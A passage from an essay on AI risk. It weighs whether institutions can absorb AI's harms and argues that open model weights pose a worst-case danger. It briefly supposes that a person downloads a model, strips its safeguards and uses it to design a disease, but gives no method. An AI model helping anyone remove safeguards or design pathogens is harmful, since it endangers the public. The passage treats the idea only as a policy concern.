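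History is biased evidence on this question, because a technology that destroyed civilization would have left no historians to record it. Institutions also took decades to deal with printing and industrial pollution, and people were harmed in the meantime. Even Makrehchi, who expects institutions to cope with AI's typical effects, compares its worst risks to those of nuclear weapons.

That division is sensible, because institutions deal much better with average users than with the worst one. Courts, employers and insurers can gradually correct a bank that relies too heavily on AI to approve loans, but they can do much less about one person who downloads a model, removes its safeguards and uses it to design a disease. Narayanan and Kapoor will have been right to treat open weights as an ordinary risk if models never become good enough to make that possible, but if models do, nobody will be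 able to recall the copies that people have already downloaded.
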